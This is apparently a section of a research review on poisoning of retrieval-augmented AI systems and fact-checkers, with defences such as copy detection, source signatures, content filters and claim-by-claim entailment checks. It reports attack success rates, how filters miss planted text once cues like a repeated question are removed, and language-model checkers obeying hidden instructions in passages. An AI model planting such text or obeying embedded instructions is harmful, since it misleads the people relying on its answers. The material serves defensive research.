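Cross-checking assumes that sources which agree have found things out separately. News outlets often have not. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and many partners were missing. They labelled 150 of the matched pairs: 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other licensed material and eight reproduced a press release. (One was republished by an aggregator, and 27 were false matches.)

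To see whether models discount such copies, the researchers gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, backed by one or more reports from invented outlets. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
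| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models, from 2024, treated reprints as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to them. Exact copies had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, but it accepted every claim that came in three wordings. SearchGEO found a similar result with varied pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note so strictly that it also rejected true claims.

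Copying can reveal itself through shared mistakes. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, reason that a question has one right answer but many wrong ones, so two independent sources seldom make the same error. Suppose two sources are each right with probability A₁ and A₂, and there are n equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong answer with probability

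(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n.

If the second copies a share c of its answers from the first, the probability is

(1 − A₁)c + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n.

With both accuracies at 0.8, ten wrong answers and c = 0.8, these come to 0.004 and 0.161. A shared error is therefore about 40 times as likely if one source copies the other. A shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely (0.768 against 0.64), so it is only weak evidence of copying.

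Dong and colleagues applied this to 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. A plain vote among the stores was right for 71% of them. Weighting stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies to 83%, and doing both to 87%. A vote among the ten stores that others copied most was right for 58%, so being copied was no sign of quality.

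The method has to estimate which answers are false as it runs. If a widely copied falsehood wins the first vote, it looks like a shared truth, so the algorithm allows for copying from the first round. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the test fails when sources copy from a good source, because they share few mistakes.

Software can also compare the texts themselves. Metales and colleagues' detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Another method, which counts the new names, dates and figures in an article, caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. The same method caught only 17% of stories that different outlets had drawn from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

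When the researchers inserted claims into real articles and gave the model only one report from each detected group of copies, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied false claims instead of 57–67%. It accepted 14% when the copies were reworded and 34% when they were reworded with invented details. Llama 3.2 improved by similar amounts. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for one model and 10 for the other. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also groups documents before the model reads them, but somebody has to supply the grouping. Neither approach stops people who agree on a lie and write it up separately, because none of their texts derives from another.

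### Verified records of origin

All these gates depend on knowing where a document came from, and an attacker can write any byline or source label. A digital signature lets the library check the origin. The publisher computes the signature from the text with a secret key, and the library's software verifies it with the publisher's public key when it indexes the document. If anyone has altered the text since, the check fails. The library needs a trustworthy record of which key belongs to which publisher, and it still needs one of the other gates to decide which publishers to admit.

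A secure web connection already confirms which site a page came from, though this is a weaker assurance. It helps little with the wiki, because the site's server delivers honest and false edits alike. A hacked newspaper site would also deliver planted text from the right address, and the text would carry a valid signature if the site signs pages automatically.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, set out what a defence based on source identity can and cannot assume. Their attacker chooses all of a document's text and every label it gives itself, so none of those labels may influence the decision. Protection against someone who registers many false identities is only as good as the issuer's checks. Their defence does not cover a well-written falsehood with a genuine origin. They also count attempts to make the system distrust honest sources as attacks. For example, if the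 library lowered a publisher's weight whenever visitors complained, a few false complaints could bury the harbour authority's record.

### What search providers state

OpenAI's public documents describe much looser rules than an approved list. *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists user intent, relevance and recency as factors in choosing ChatGPT's search results. It does not list a publisher's reliability, though it does not present the list as complete. The company may also leave out sites with illegal, harmful or sensitive content. The *Publishers and Developers* FAQ states that any public website can appear in ChatGPT search, but that a site must allow OpenAI's crawler for its text to appear in summaries.

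Another OpenAI product, Deep Research, appears more selective in practice. It hardly ever cited user-generated pages in the Cornell Tech study. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this came from retrieval, selection or citation, so it is not evidence of a rule against such pages.

According to a China Advertising Association official quoted by 上观新闻, DeepSeek relies mainly on government sites, registered brand sites, reports by authoritative bodies and central media. It uses licensed local and trade media for support and treats unlicensed personal accounts as high-risk. This account fits DeepSeek's failure to cite any of the articles that Liu and colleagues planted, but seems to conflict with their finding that most of its ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. Both findings could fit the described policy if DeepSeek ranks accounts instead of whole sites, but neither confirms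 it.

Perplexity may also rate sources. Search Engine Journal's *How Perplexity Actually Picks Sources* (2026) describes a practitioner who captured the data behind Perplexity's answers and found that some results included a note calling the site "credible" or "trusted". The captures do not show how much the note affects an answer, and the practitioner found that the field containing this note had changed within about four weeks.

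### Honest sources that a gate shuts out

A new website has no record from which to estimate its reliability. Under the weights of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, an unknown source ranks below a forum post, however good the source is. The models tested in *Whose Facts Win?* were themselves biased towards newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The harbour authority's record, which few people read and nobody copied, would do badly on all these measures unless someone had put it on an approved list.

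Requiring a second source also excludes true claims. Metales and colleagues simulated a rule that accepted a claim only after two apparently separate sources had reported it. The rule accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had only one source, and 22% when four fifths did. It still accepted 43–46% of the copied lies, because the detector missed some copies and counted them as new sources.

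上观新闻 reports that some journalists and academics in China have called for a national list of approved sources for AI models, with priority for mainstream media. Such a list would make planting text harder, but whoever kept it would also decide which publishers could contradict the mainstream account. The library could relax its own rule by admitting unlisted pages only when no approved source answers the question. An attacker would then do best to target the questions that approved sources leave unanswered, where no other document contradicts the planted one.

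## Screening documents by what they contain

When no approved source answers a question, the library has to leave it unanswered or admit a page from an unfamiliar publisher. Before admitting the page, it can apply a content filter, which accepts or rejects a retrieved document based on the form or content of its text. Most published filters check for one or more of four signs: wording that a language model predicts badly, unusual similarity to the question, near-identical documents, and contradiction with the other documents. Planted text often shows these signs, but legitimate text can show any of them too.

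### Text that is hard to predict

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives word i after reading the words before it. If a three-word text has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Filters often compute perplexity with a small, old model such as GPT-2, from 2019.

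Some attackers tune the wording of a text to the retriever, which can produce strings of words that nobody would write. Such text has a high perplexity, but false statements written by a language model usually do not. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIS* that these statements are often more fluent than genuine web pages. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexities of clean and planted texts overlapped considerably. In the library, a perplexity filter would be more likely to reject the 1887 newspaper, with its old-fashioned wording and scanning errors, than the edited wiki page.

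Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, tested a perplexity filter on five collections. It rejected 14–22% of honest texts when there was no attack, and it missed 37–59% of planted texts made by the PoisonedRAG method. Their own filter, RAGuard, compares the two halves of each text, on the theory that planted text is less even in quality:

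1. The system retrieves 15 texts instead of five, so that more honest ones are among them.
2. It splits each text in two and measures how predictable each half is.
3. It rejects a text if the halves differ unusually, if either half is unusually hard to predict, or if the text is unusually close to the question.
4. The model reads the top five of the remaining texts.

A result is "unusual" if it falls beyond a limit that only 2.5% of 1,000 texts sampled from the corpus exceed. The difference between the halves has an upper and a lower limit, and the other two tests have one limit each, so up to 4 × 2.5% = 10% of legitimate texts could fail. For example, a newspaper chunk that begins with an article and ends with a tide table might fail.

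Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard missed 3–8% of the PoisonedRAG texts and rejected 2–10% of the honest ones. The second range may be unreliable. On Natural Questions, RAGuard rejected 2.8% of honest texts, but a version without one of its three tests rejected 40%. RAGuard discards a text if it fails any one test, so removing a test cannot increase rejections. Either one of these figures is wrong or the two come from different set-ups.

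### Closeness to the question

A planted text must be similar to the question for the system to retrieve it, and many of the texts in published attacks repeat the question word for word. But the retriever also selects legitimate documents for their similarity to the question. A page titled "When did the Orrin Bay lighthouse open?" could be the best source in the corpus, and a similarity filter would treat it as suspicious. Almost any page about the lighthouse is unusually similar to the question compared with a random sample of the library's 40,000 items. When Cheng and colleagues used RAGuard's similarity test alone, it missed between 30% and 80% of the planted texts.

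Bin Munir and colleagues use a narrower test, which rejects a text if its opening words largely repeat the question. Together with a clustering filter, it cut the success rate of a PoisonedRAG-style attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions. But the test depends on literal repetition, and it rejected almost none of the planted texts that paraphrased the question.

### Documents that resemble one another

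An attacker may try to fill the top results by having a language model write several passages for the same question and the same false answer. These passages tend to resemble one another, and the first stage of *TrustRAG* uses this resemblance to filter them out. The k-means algorithm sorts the retrieved documents' embeddings into two clusters, placing each document in the cluster whose average is nearest. TrustRAG then removes a cluster whose members are too alike, with thresholds of 0.85 for cosine similarity and 0.25 for ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. The second measure protects legitimate documents that land in a cluster with a single planted one, because their wording differs from the planted document's. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) likewise removes documents that lie too close to the centre of a cluster.

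Clean documents also form tight groups. Several guidebooks may copy one paragraph, and news outlets often reprint the same story. When no text was planted, TrustRAG's first stage removed 15–29% of clean documents in the main tests by Zhou and colleagues and 21–47% in those by Cheng and colleagues.

TrustRAG is designed to leave a lone planted passage to its second stage, in which the model writes down what it already knows, compares this with the remaining documents, discards conflicting material and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. With one planted passage among five documents, the attack on GPT-4o (a 2024 model) succeeded on 39% of Natural Questions targets without a defence, on 35% after the first stage, and on 4% after both. Most of this protection came from GPT-4o's own knowledge, which was enough to answer 76% of these questions correctly without any documents.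 The model would have no such knowledge of Orrin Bay. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) found that how much TrustRAG helps also depends on how the answers are scored.

### Contradiction and agreement

A filter can detect that the wiki page's 1902 contradicts the newspaper's 1887, but it needs another rule to choose which document to drop. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of documents that are consistent with each other. TRIS compares each document with the model's own belief and drops only those that clearly contradict it.

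Legitimate documents contradict each other when one is outdated, mistaken or about a different subject. A true correction also contradicts what the model learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues found that their check sometimes discarded clean passages. They attribute much of the accuracy loss on HotpotQA to these discards. Accuracy under attack on that dataset stayed 16 points below that of an unattacked system.

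Other filters treat agreement between documents as a warning sign. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which measures how strongly each word in the retrieved documents pushes the model towards an answer. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several documents. In tests with three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-4B and Phi-4-mini, it raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary clean retrievals. The rate rose to 39% (20 of 51 tests) on 17 clean retrievals selected because at least three passages supported the correct answer. So if the newspaper, the council minutes and a guidebook all give 1887, TRACE may flag them as planted, even though a vote would count their agreement as evidence for the date.

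### Cues in the test sets

Papers on filters often report that the filters catch nearly all planted text. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026) examined how researchers built the planted texts in such tests and found that many could be recognised without judging their content.

Kumar and Sahaym measured containment, the share of planted texts that include the target question word for word, and length overlap, the share whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of honest texts in the same corpus. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the question at the front of every passage, so its containment is 100%. In a medical corpus they built, length overlap was zero, and a filter that only counted words caught every planted text without rejecting any honest one.

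Kumar and Sahaym then surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used planted texts that contained the question, and five had a different cue, such as unusual length or a repeated fragment. Two had neither, and the published material on the other six was not enough to tell. In one of the five, the honest texts all had 100 words and the planted ones typically had 119 to 162. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter used, so readers cannot tell how much honest text it would discard. *TrustRAG* describes its standard test as leaving the question out of the planted texts, but Kumar and Sahaym found no such option in its released attack code.

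To measure the effect of the question, they deleted it from each of the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the passages among its ten results. The table shows how several filters performed before and after the deletion. Its last column gives the share of honest documents each filter rejected, averaged over four corpora (general, medical, financial and legal), with the question included.

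| Filter | Planted texts missed, question included | Planted texts missed, question removed | Honest documents rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 24.4% |
| Contradiction | 93.5% | 86.6% | 42.0% |
| Search for the question only | 0.0% | 88.2% | 8.9% |

RAGuard's miss rate rose from 0.191 to 0.763 without the repeated question, so most of its success had depended on that question. The last row is a reference test that checks for little else, and it beat RAGuard when the question was present. The performance of TrustRAG's first stage fell much less, because the five passages about each question still resembled one another. That resemblance is also a feature of this attack, and it would be absent if only one passage were planted.

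The false-positive rates vary widely between corpora. TrustRAG's first stage rejected 1.4% of legitimate documents in the medical corpus and 66.5% in the financial one, perhaps because passages from financial reports are so alike. TrustRAG can also block an attack by removing every document. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five results for each of 100 questions. All five results were planted for 86 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no documents for 84.

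The contradiction filter's 0.420 is a harsh measure of ReliabilityRAG, the method it was based on. ReliabilityRAG first has a language model answer from each document, which lets it discard irrelevant pages. Kumar and Sahaym's version skipped this step and ran a small contradiction checker. For the general corpus, about half of the ten candidates were planted, but ReliabilityRAG's guarantee requires fewer than half. The result still illustrates how the filter fails outside that limit, keeping nearly all of the planted texts and rejecting almost half of the honest ones.

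Cheng and colleagues reported much better results for RAGuard, which missed at most 7.7% of planted texts even after GPT-4 or human annotators had reworded them. They released no code, so nobody can check whether those texts still contained the question. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own reimplementation, using 40 questions per corpus and corpora of only 21,000 to 34,000 documents. They also had to generate the planted texts themselves for the other three corpora. Their two measures predicted fairly well which corpora would make filters look good, but predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and filter. The measures are therefore more useful for warning that a test set may make filters look good than for predicting how a particular filter will perform.

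### Ranking documents and deciding which to reject

Many filters score each document by how suspicious it looks and reject those above a fixed threshold. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate planted documents from honest ones, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that a random planted document scores higher than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

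Suppose the library's filter rejects scores of 0.5 and above. It chose this threshold when planted pages scored over 0.9 and honest ones under 0.35. Then planted pages appear without the cue that had raised their scores:

- planted pages: 0.40, 0.35, 0.30
- honest pages: 0.32, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05

The planted page has the higher score in 14 of the 15 possible pairs of one planted and one honest page, so the AUROC is 14/15, or 0.93. Yet the filter admits all three planted pages, because no page reaches its threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 would catch all three but also reject one honest page.

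Kumar and Sahaym observed this with a scorer they had trained themselves. It had caught every planted text in the medical corpus. Once the planted texts were as long as honest ones, its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at its own threshold. With a threshold that rejected 5% of honest documents, it would have missed 32.1%. The scorer had learned that short documents were planted, so it treated longer ones as more likely to be honest. When the researchers removed document length from its inputs, the miss rate in a similar run fell from 98.8% to 2.6%.

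RAGuard failed differently. Without the question, its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and with a threshold that rejected 5% of honest documents it would still have missed 79.6% of the planted ones. Moving the threshold would not fix this, because the ranking itself had become less accurate. Readers need the miss rate to know how a filter performs at its threshold and the AUROC to judge whether another threshold would help.

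The right threshold also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a document is planted, and suppose that admitting a planted document does ρ times as much harm as rejecting an honest one. The expected harm is ρp if the filter admits the document and 1 − p if it rejects it, so it should reject when

p ≥ 1/(1 + ρ).

With ρ = 3 the threshold is 0.25. This rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which they were not once the cues had changed. The usual test sets also may not show whether a threshold is well chosen. In 12 of 26 combinations of corpus and attack, the cues had pushed the scores towards 0 or 1, so this rule, a plain threshold of 0.5 and a version adjusted for trust in the source made identical decisions.

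### Uses for content filters

Test sets usually contain far more planted text than a real system would retrieve. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the documents the library retrieves is planted, and that its filter has the rates the table gives for RAGuard with the question included. Out of 10,000 retrieved documents, the filter would catch eight of the ten planted ones and reject about 979 honest ones. Fewer than one rejection in 100 would be correct. Cheng and colleagues argue that the honest texts RAGuard removes are mostly irrelevant or poor, which would limit the damage. On a local subject, though, the filter may reject the only document that contradicts a false date.

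A filter also has few signals for detecting a plain false date. "1902" is about as predictable as "1887", the wiki page is no more similar to the question than the newspaper is, and the page need not resemble any other document. Attackers who know how a filter works can generally get much more text past it than would be expected from the standard tests. For this reason, Kumar and Sahaym do not claim that their own scorer provides protection.

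Filters work better on crude or mass-produced text, such as garbled passages, pages that open with a likely question, and batches of near-copies. Removing near-copies can also stop a model from treating them as confirmation of one another. Some newer filters discard fewer clean documents. *GuardRAG* reports rejecting at most 10% of clean documents while catching at least 95% of planted ones on average, although the PoisonedRAG texts in its tests may have made this easier. The filters that need less computation add little delay. On an ordinary desktop processor, TrustRAG's first stage took about 0.13 seconds per question and RAGuard about 0.49, compared with 7.3 seconds for the contradiction check.

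False alarms do less harm if a filter flags documents instead of deleting them. The library could apply its filters only to pages from publishers it has not approved, and send any flagged pages to a librarian. If the wiki page and the newspaper disagree, the librarian can look up the date before the website gives either answer.

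## Checking each claim against the text cited for it

Source gates and content filters decide which documents the model reads. After the model answers, a per-claim entailment check splits the answer into single claims and tests whether a source entails each one. This catches statements that the model invented or garbled. A false date copied correctly from a planted page is harder to catch, because the page supports it.

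### The steps and the rule

Once the library's model has drafted an answer, the check runs in four steps:

1. The software splits the draft into claims, each short enough to be true or false as a whole.
2. It finds the passage offered for each claim, either by following the draft's own citation or by comparing the claim with every admitted document.
3. A checker, usually a small entailment model or a large language model, scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the passage supports the claim.
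4. The software keeps the claims that pass. It removes the others, or has the model rewrite them to match a source and checks them again.

Under the basic rule, a claim c passes if

max s(D, c) ≥ t,

where s(D, c) is the entailment score for document D, t is the threshold, and the maximum covers all admitted documents. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small model for this task, applies this rule with a default threshold of 0.5.

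Because only the highest score counts, one supporting document is enough for a claim to pass, and adding documents can never make a passing claim fail. But each added document gives the checker another chance to pass an unsupported claim by mistake. If each comparison has a 2% chance of wrongly finding support and the errors are independent, an unsupported claim checked against ten documents passes about 18% of the time.

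Some systems score the whole answer instead. *Bidirectional RAG* (2025) takes the highest entailment score for each sentence, averages these scores over the answer, and requires an average of at least 0.65. An answer whose three sentences score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 passes with an average of 0.67, even though nothing supports the third sentence. The system also stores accepted answers for later retrieval, so a false claim that passes once could later be retrieved as a source.

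*Cordon-MAS* (2026) verifies claims before the answer is written rather than after. A model then writes the answer from the verified claims alone. If those claims are not enough to answer the question, the model has to say so.

### From grading biographies to checking answers

The method began as a way to grade long texts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check each claim against Wikipedia. Grading whole sentences would have been too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. The score of a text y is

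f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y).

InstructGPT averaged 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers built an automated version, whose estimates differed from the human scores by less than 2%. The score doesn't penalise omissions, so a system can raise it by leaving out doubtful claims.

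The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the same three assumptions. Planted text can break the third assumption, and even Wikipedia does not fully satisfy it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and traced one to a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself.

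SAFE, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024, looked for evidence with Google Search instead of in one fixed source. It could therefore check claims on many more subjects, but its evidence could include anything the search returned.

The next problem was cost, because a biography of 110–150 words contains 26–41 claims, and comparing each with five documents takes 130–205 checks. The best model in *MiniCheck*, with 770 million parameters, was as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. It was trained partly on documents in which a claim followed only from two sentences together, and on versions of them with one of those sentences missing.

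Newer general-purpose models still often misjudge entailment. Kohli tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, and each mislabelled 28–36% of the MNLI sentence pairs. The pairs included many on which people disagree, so the claims in an ordinary answer may be easier to label. On the pairs that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", although that label was correct for only 16.5% of the full set. In the library's check, wrongly labelling a claim as a contradiction would remove a true claim. Adding a second checker helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

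### Three claims about the lighthouse

Suppose a visitor asks the library for a short history of the lighthouse. The search returns a council minute, the old newspaper and the edited wiki page, and the model drafts three claims. The entailment scores in the table are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Claim | Council minute | Newspaper | Edited wiki page | Highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
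| The council repainted the tower in 1931 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.96 | Kept |
| The lighthouse opened in 1902 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Kept |
| It was the first lighthouse on this coast | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | Removed |

The check removes the third claim, which the model made up, but leaves in the planted page's false date. The newspaper's date of 1887 makes no difference. *MiniCheck* treats a document that contradicts a claim the same as one that does not mention it, because contradictions were rare in its test data. A checker could instead reject any claim that some document contradicts, but then the wiki page could also cause it to reject the true date.

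If a source gate excludes the wiki because anyone can edit it, the highest score for the second claim falls from 0.98 to 0.02, and the claim fails. If the software then has the model rewrite the claim from the remaining documents, the model can give 1887, which the newspaper supports. If the search had not returned the newspaper, the answer would contain no opening date.

The gate has to cover the checker as well as the model that writes the answer. If the checker ran its own web search, as SAFE does, it could find the wiki page again and approve 1902. The gate also has a drawback. If the wiki was the only source for the name of the first keeper, the check would remove that name even if it was correct. The library still needs the check with the gate in place, because a model that reads only documents without planted text can still produce the unsupported claim about the first lighthouse on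 the coast.

### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful to a source if the source entails it, and true if it matches the facts. The 1902 date is faithful to the wiki page but false. None of the three documents entails the claim about the first lighthouse on the coast, but it could still be true. An entailment check measures only faithfulness, so it supports the truth of an answer only as far as the sources are reliable.

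Min and colleagues built this limit into their definition. They asked whether a source that users trust supported a claim, not whether the claim was true in general. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) argues that this limit matters more as models improve. Leading systems invent fewer references than they used to, but even a system that cites without error needs trustworthy sources. A curated collection provides them but cannot cover every question, while the open web covers almost any question with material of uneven quality.

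A different kind of support test can even favour falsehoods. Khan and colleagues built one into DebateGraph, their shared memory for debating agents. Before storing a new fact, the memory gave it a trust score that depended partly on "groundedness". Here, the term means that the memory already contains the two things the fact connects, not that a text entails the fact.

All 122 planted falsehoods connected things already in the memory, but only 53% of the correct answers were already there. The falsehoods therefore scored higher than true facts that mentioned something for the first time, and only repetitions of stored facts scored higher than the falsehoods. In the library, "lighthouse, opened in, 1902" would score well if the year already appeared in another record, while the first document to name the architect would score badly.

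In its original form, the test rejected none of the 122 planted facts, and after several repairs it rejected three. Once the agents could see most of the conflicting facts, switching the test on lowered the average F1 score by 0.075. Switching it on also let new entries mark older ones as out of date, which happened 123 times and affected some true facts. Khan and colleagues conclude that deciding what to admit to a memory probably requires corroboration or information about sources.

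Entailment checks have a similar bias against new information. The first document to report a discovery contains claims that no other document supports, so a check that excludes this document would reject them. A planted claim that comes with its own page would not be rejected for this reason if the system admits the page.

### Planted evidence in fact-checking

Automated fact-checkers perform much the same test on claims that people make. They retrieve evidence and decide whether it supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, measured how false evidence affects these systems. They used claims from FEVER, a large collection that people had checked against Wikipedia, and selected those that Wikipedia refuted or did not settle. They then used a text generator to write false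 articles about each claim and added these to the evidence.

The table shows the share of claims that three fact-checkers labelled correctly. All three used small language models of that period.

| Fact-checker | Original evidence | At most one planted sentence retrieved | All planted articles available | Planted articles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73.1% | 34.8% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| KGAT | 70.8% | 34.1% | 29.0% | 23.4% |
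| MLA | 75.9% | 60.9% | 51.9% | 29.1% |

A single planted sentence caused most of the harm to CorefBERT and KGAT. The planted text changed many verdicts to "supported", as intended. Random Wikipedia sentences in the same places caused far less harm.

Genuine evidence against the claim gave some protection. MLA's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 71.8% on claims that Wikipedia refuted, but from 73.1% to 31.9% on claims it neither confirmed nor refuted. The library has the same problem with questions that only one page answers.

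In another test, Du and colleagues added 74 million real news documents instead of the generated articles. CorefBERT's accuracy fell only to 70.4%, so the false text's relevance to the claim mattered much more than the amount of text added. Changing existing articles lowered accuracy about as much as adding new ones. CorefBERT scored 32.6% when they inserted a reworded version of the claim into relevant Wikipedia articles.

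The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The generator worked from the exact wording of each claim, and for about 20% of the claims it copied that wording into an article. The researchers also assumed that the fact-checkers' search would find articles with suitable titles.

Later studies used larger models and included more genuine evidence. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 400 claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from clean evidence, 100 from each of four collections, on general knowledge, science, climate and health. They then planted up to five passages per claim and tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, none of them newer than early 2025.

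With five planted passages per claim, the models gave the attacker's verdict 86% of the time when the system retrieved five passages, and 75% of the time when it retrieved ten, at least half of which were not planted. With only one planted passage per claim and ten retrieved, GPT-4o still gave the attacker's verdict on 21–48% of claims, depending on the collection. The models' justifications also repeated the false verdicts, so a reader could not rely on them to reveal the error.

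Splitting a claim into parts gives some protection. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested InFact and DEFAME, two fact-checkers that investigate the parts of a claim separately. In one example, the claim is that Sean Connery refused in a letter to appear in an Apple commercial. False evidence about the refusal does not answer the question of where the letter first appeared, and honest evidence traces it to a satirical website. But the protection was much weaker when the planted evidence also addressed the parts. Such evidence succeeded 8.9–21.2 percentage points more often than PoisonedRAG texts about the whole claim.

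False evidence can also harm a fact-checker during training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) added false sentences to a small classifier's training evidence. These made up 3.1% of the sentences in one collection and 7.4% in the other. The test evidence was clean, but in the worst case the classifier's F1 score for assigning labels fell from 0.280 to 0.148. This is training-data poisoning, so removing the false sentences from the index would not repair the classifier.

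Qazi and colleagues also propose a filter that discards ten of every 20 retrieved sentences. It removed 70–86% of the false sentences, though discarding ten at random would remove about half.

Researchers disagree about how realistic these attacks are. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) objects that they often require strong control over the evidence, which is hard to get when a fact-checker searches the open web. This criticism is fair for the experiments above, in which the researchers put the false text into the collections themselves. It applies less to obscure subjects, since most of the AI search tools that Liu and colleagues tested cited articles about a concept that the researchers had made up and posted online. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) judges current defences insufficient against several kinds of evidence manipulation, including attacks with a single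 document.

### Errors in the check itself

The first step, splitting the draft into claims, can introduce errors. If the draft states that "some guidebooks give 1902 as the opening date", careless splitting could turn this into the claim that the lighthouse opened in 1902. The checker would then test a claim that the answer never made. But if sentences are left whole, the checker can miss one wrong part among correct ones. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary states that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, an interview, the expert disagrees only about labour.

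The best model in that study matched GPT-4 without splitting sentences first, so splitting may be unnecessary for a model trained to check every part of a sentence. It still helps when the software needs to remove one part and keep the rest.

A claim can also lose its context. "It opened in 1887" means little without the sentence before it, so some systems first rewrite each claim to name its subject. Even "the lighthouse opened in 1821" might wrongly pass if Orrin Bay had an older lighthouse and the checker read a page about that one. Context also matters when one claim depends on another. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, some claims made sense only if an earlier, unsupported claim was true.

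Other claims need more than one passage, such as the claim about who was mayor when the lighthouse opened. The basic rule would remove a correct answer because neither the newspaper nor the council minutes entails it alone. *MiniCheck* suggests joining several documents before scoring the claim, though none of its test collections required this. However, joining documents can combine planted text with genuine text. The edited wiki page and the accurate minutes for 1902 would together entail the wrong mayor.

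A checker that is itself a language model may follow instructions in the text it checks. Wu and colleagues tested such attacks for comparison. With one planted passage of instructions per claim and ten passages retrieved, Llama 3.3 70B gave the attacker's verdict on 31–50% of claims, o1-mini on 14–24% and GPT-4o on 6–18%. All three models date from 2024. The newer models in SearchGEO almost never followed hidden instructions, but their task was to recommend products, so the result may not carry over to checking claims. Qazi and colleagues note that replacing their small classifier with a language model might improve the comparison of passages, but the model might also follow instructions in them.

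A checker given no documents would avoid these instructions, but Becker and colleagues added such a verifier to their debates and it never raised accuracy.

### Support from more than one source

A stricter rule accepts a claim only if at least two independent sources support it. In the library's example, 1902 would fail because only the wiki page gives it. The repainting in 1931 would fail too, since only the council minute records it. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, such a rule rejected most true claims when few of them had a second source.

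*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) gathers evidence for each claim from several sources and takes a vote that accounts for contradictions. *AutoVerifier* (2026) rates each source's independence as high, medium or low, based on shared authors, shared institutions and how closely citations link the sources. It also follows citations back to check that the cited work supports the claim, which could expose a planted review that misrepresents a real authority. But an invented author shares no colleagues or institution with anyone, so *AutoVerifier* might rate that author's page as highly independent.

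Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, looked at how often real answers meet a two-source standard. They took 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that an automatic check had already accepted as correct. For each answer, they asked whether a main claim had a relevant citation, whether at least two cited sources supported it, whether those sources had independent origins, and whether the answer dealt properly with any conflict.

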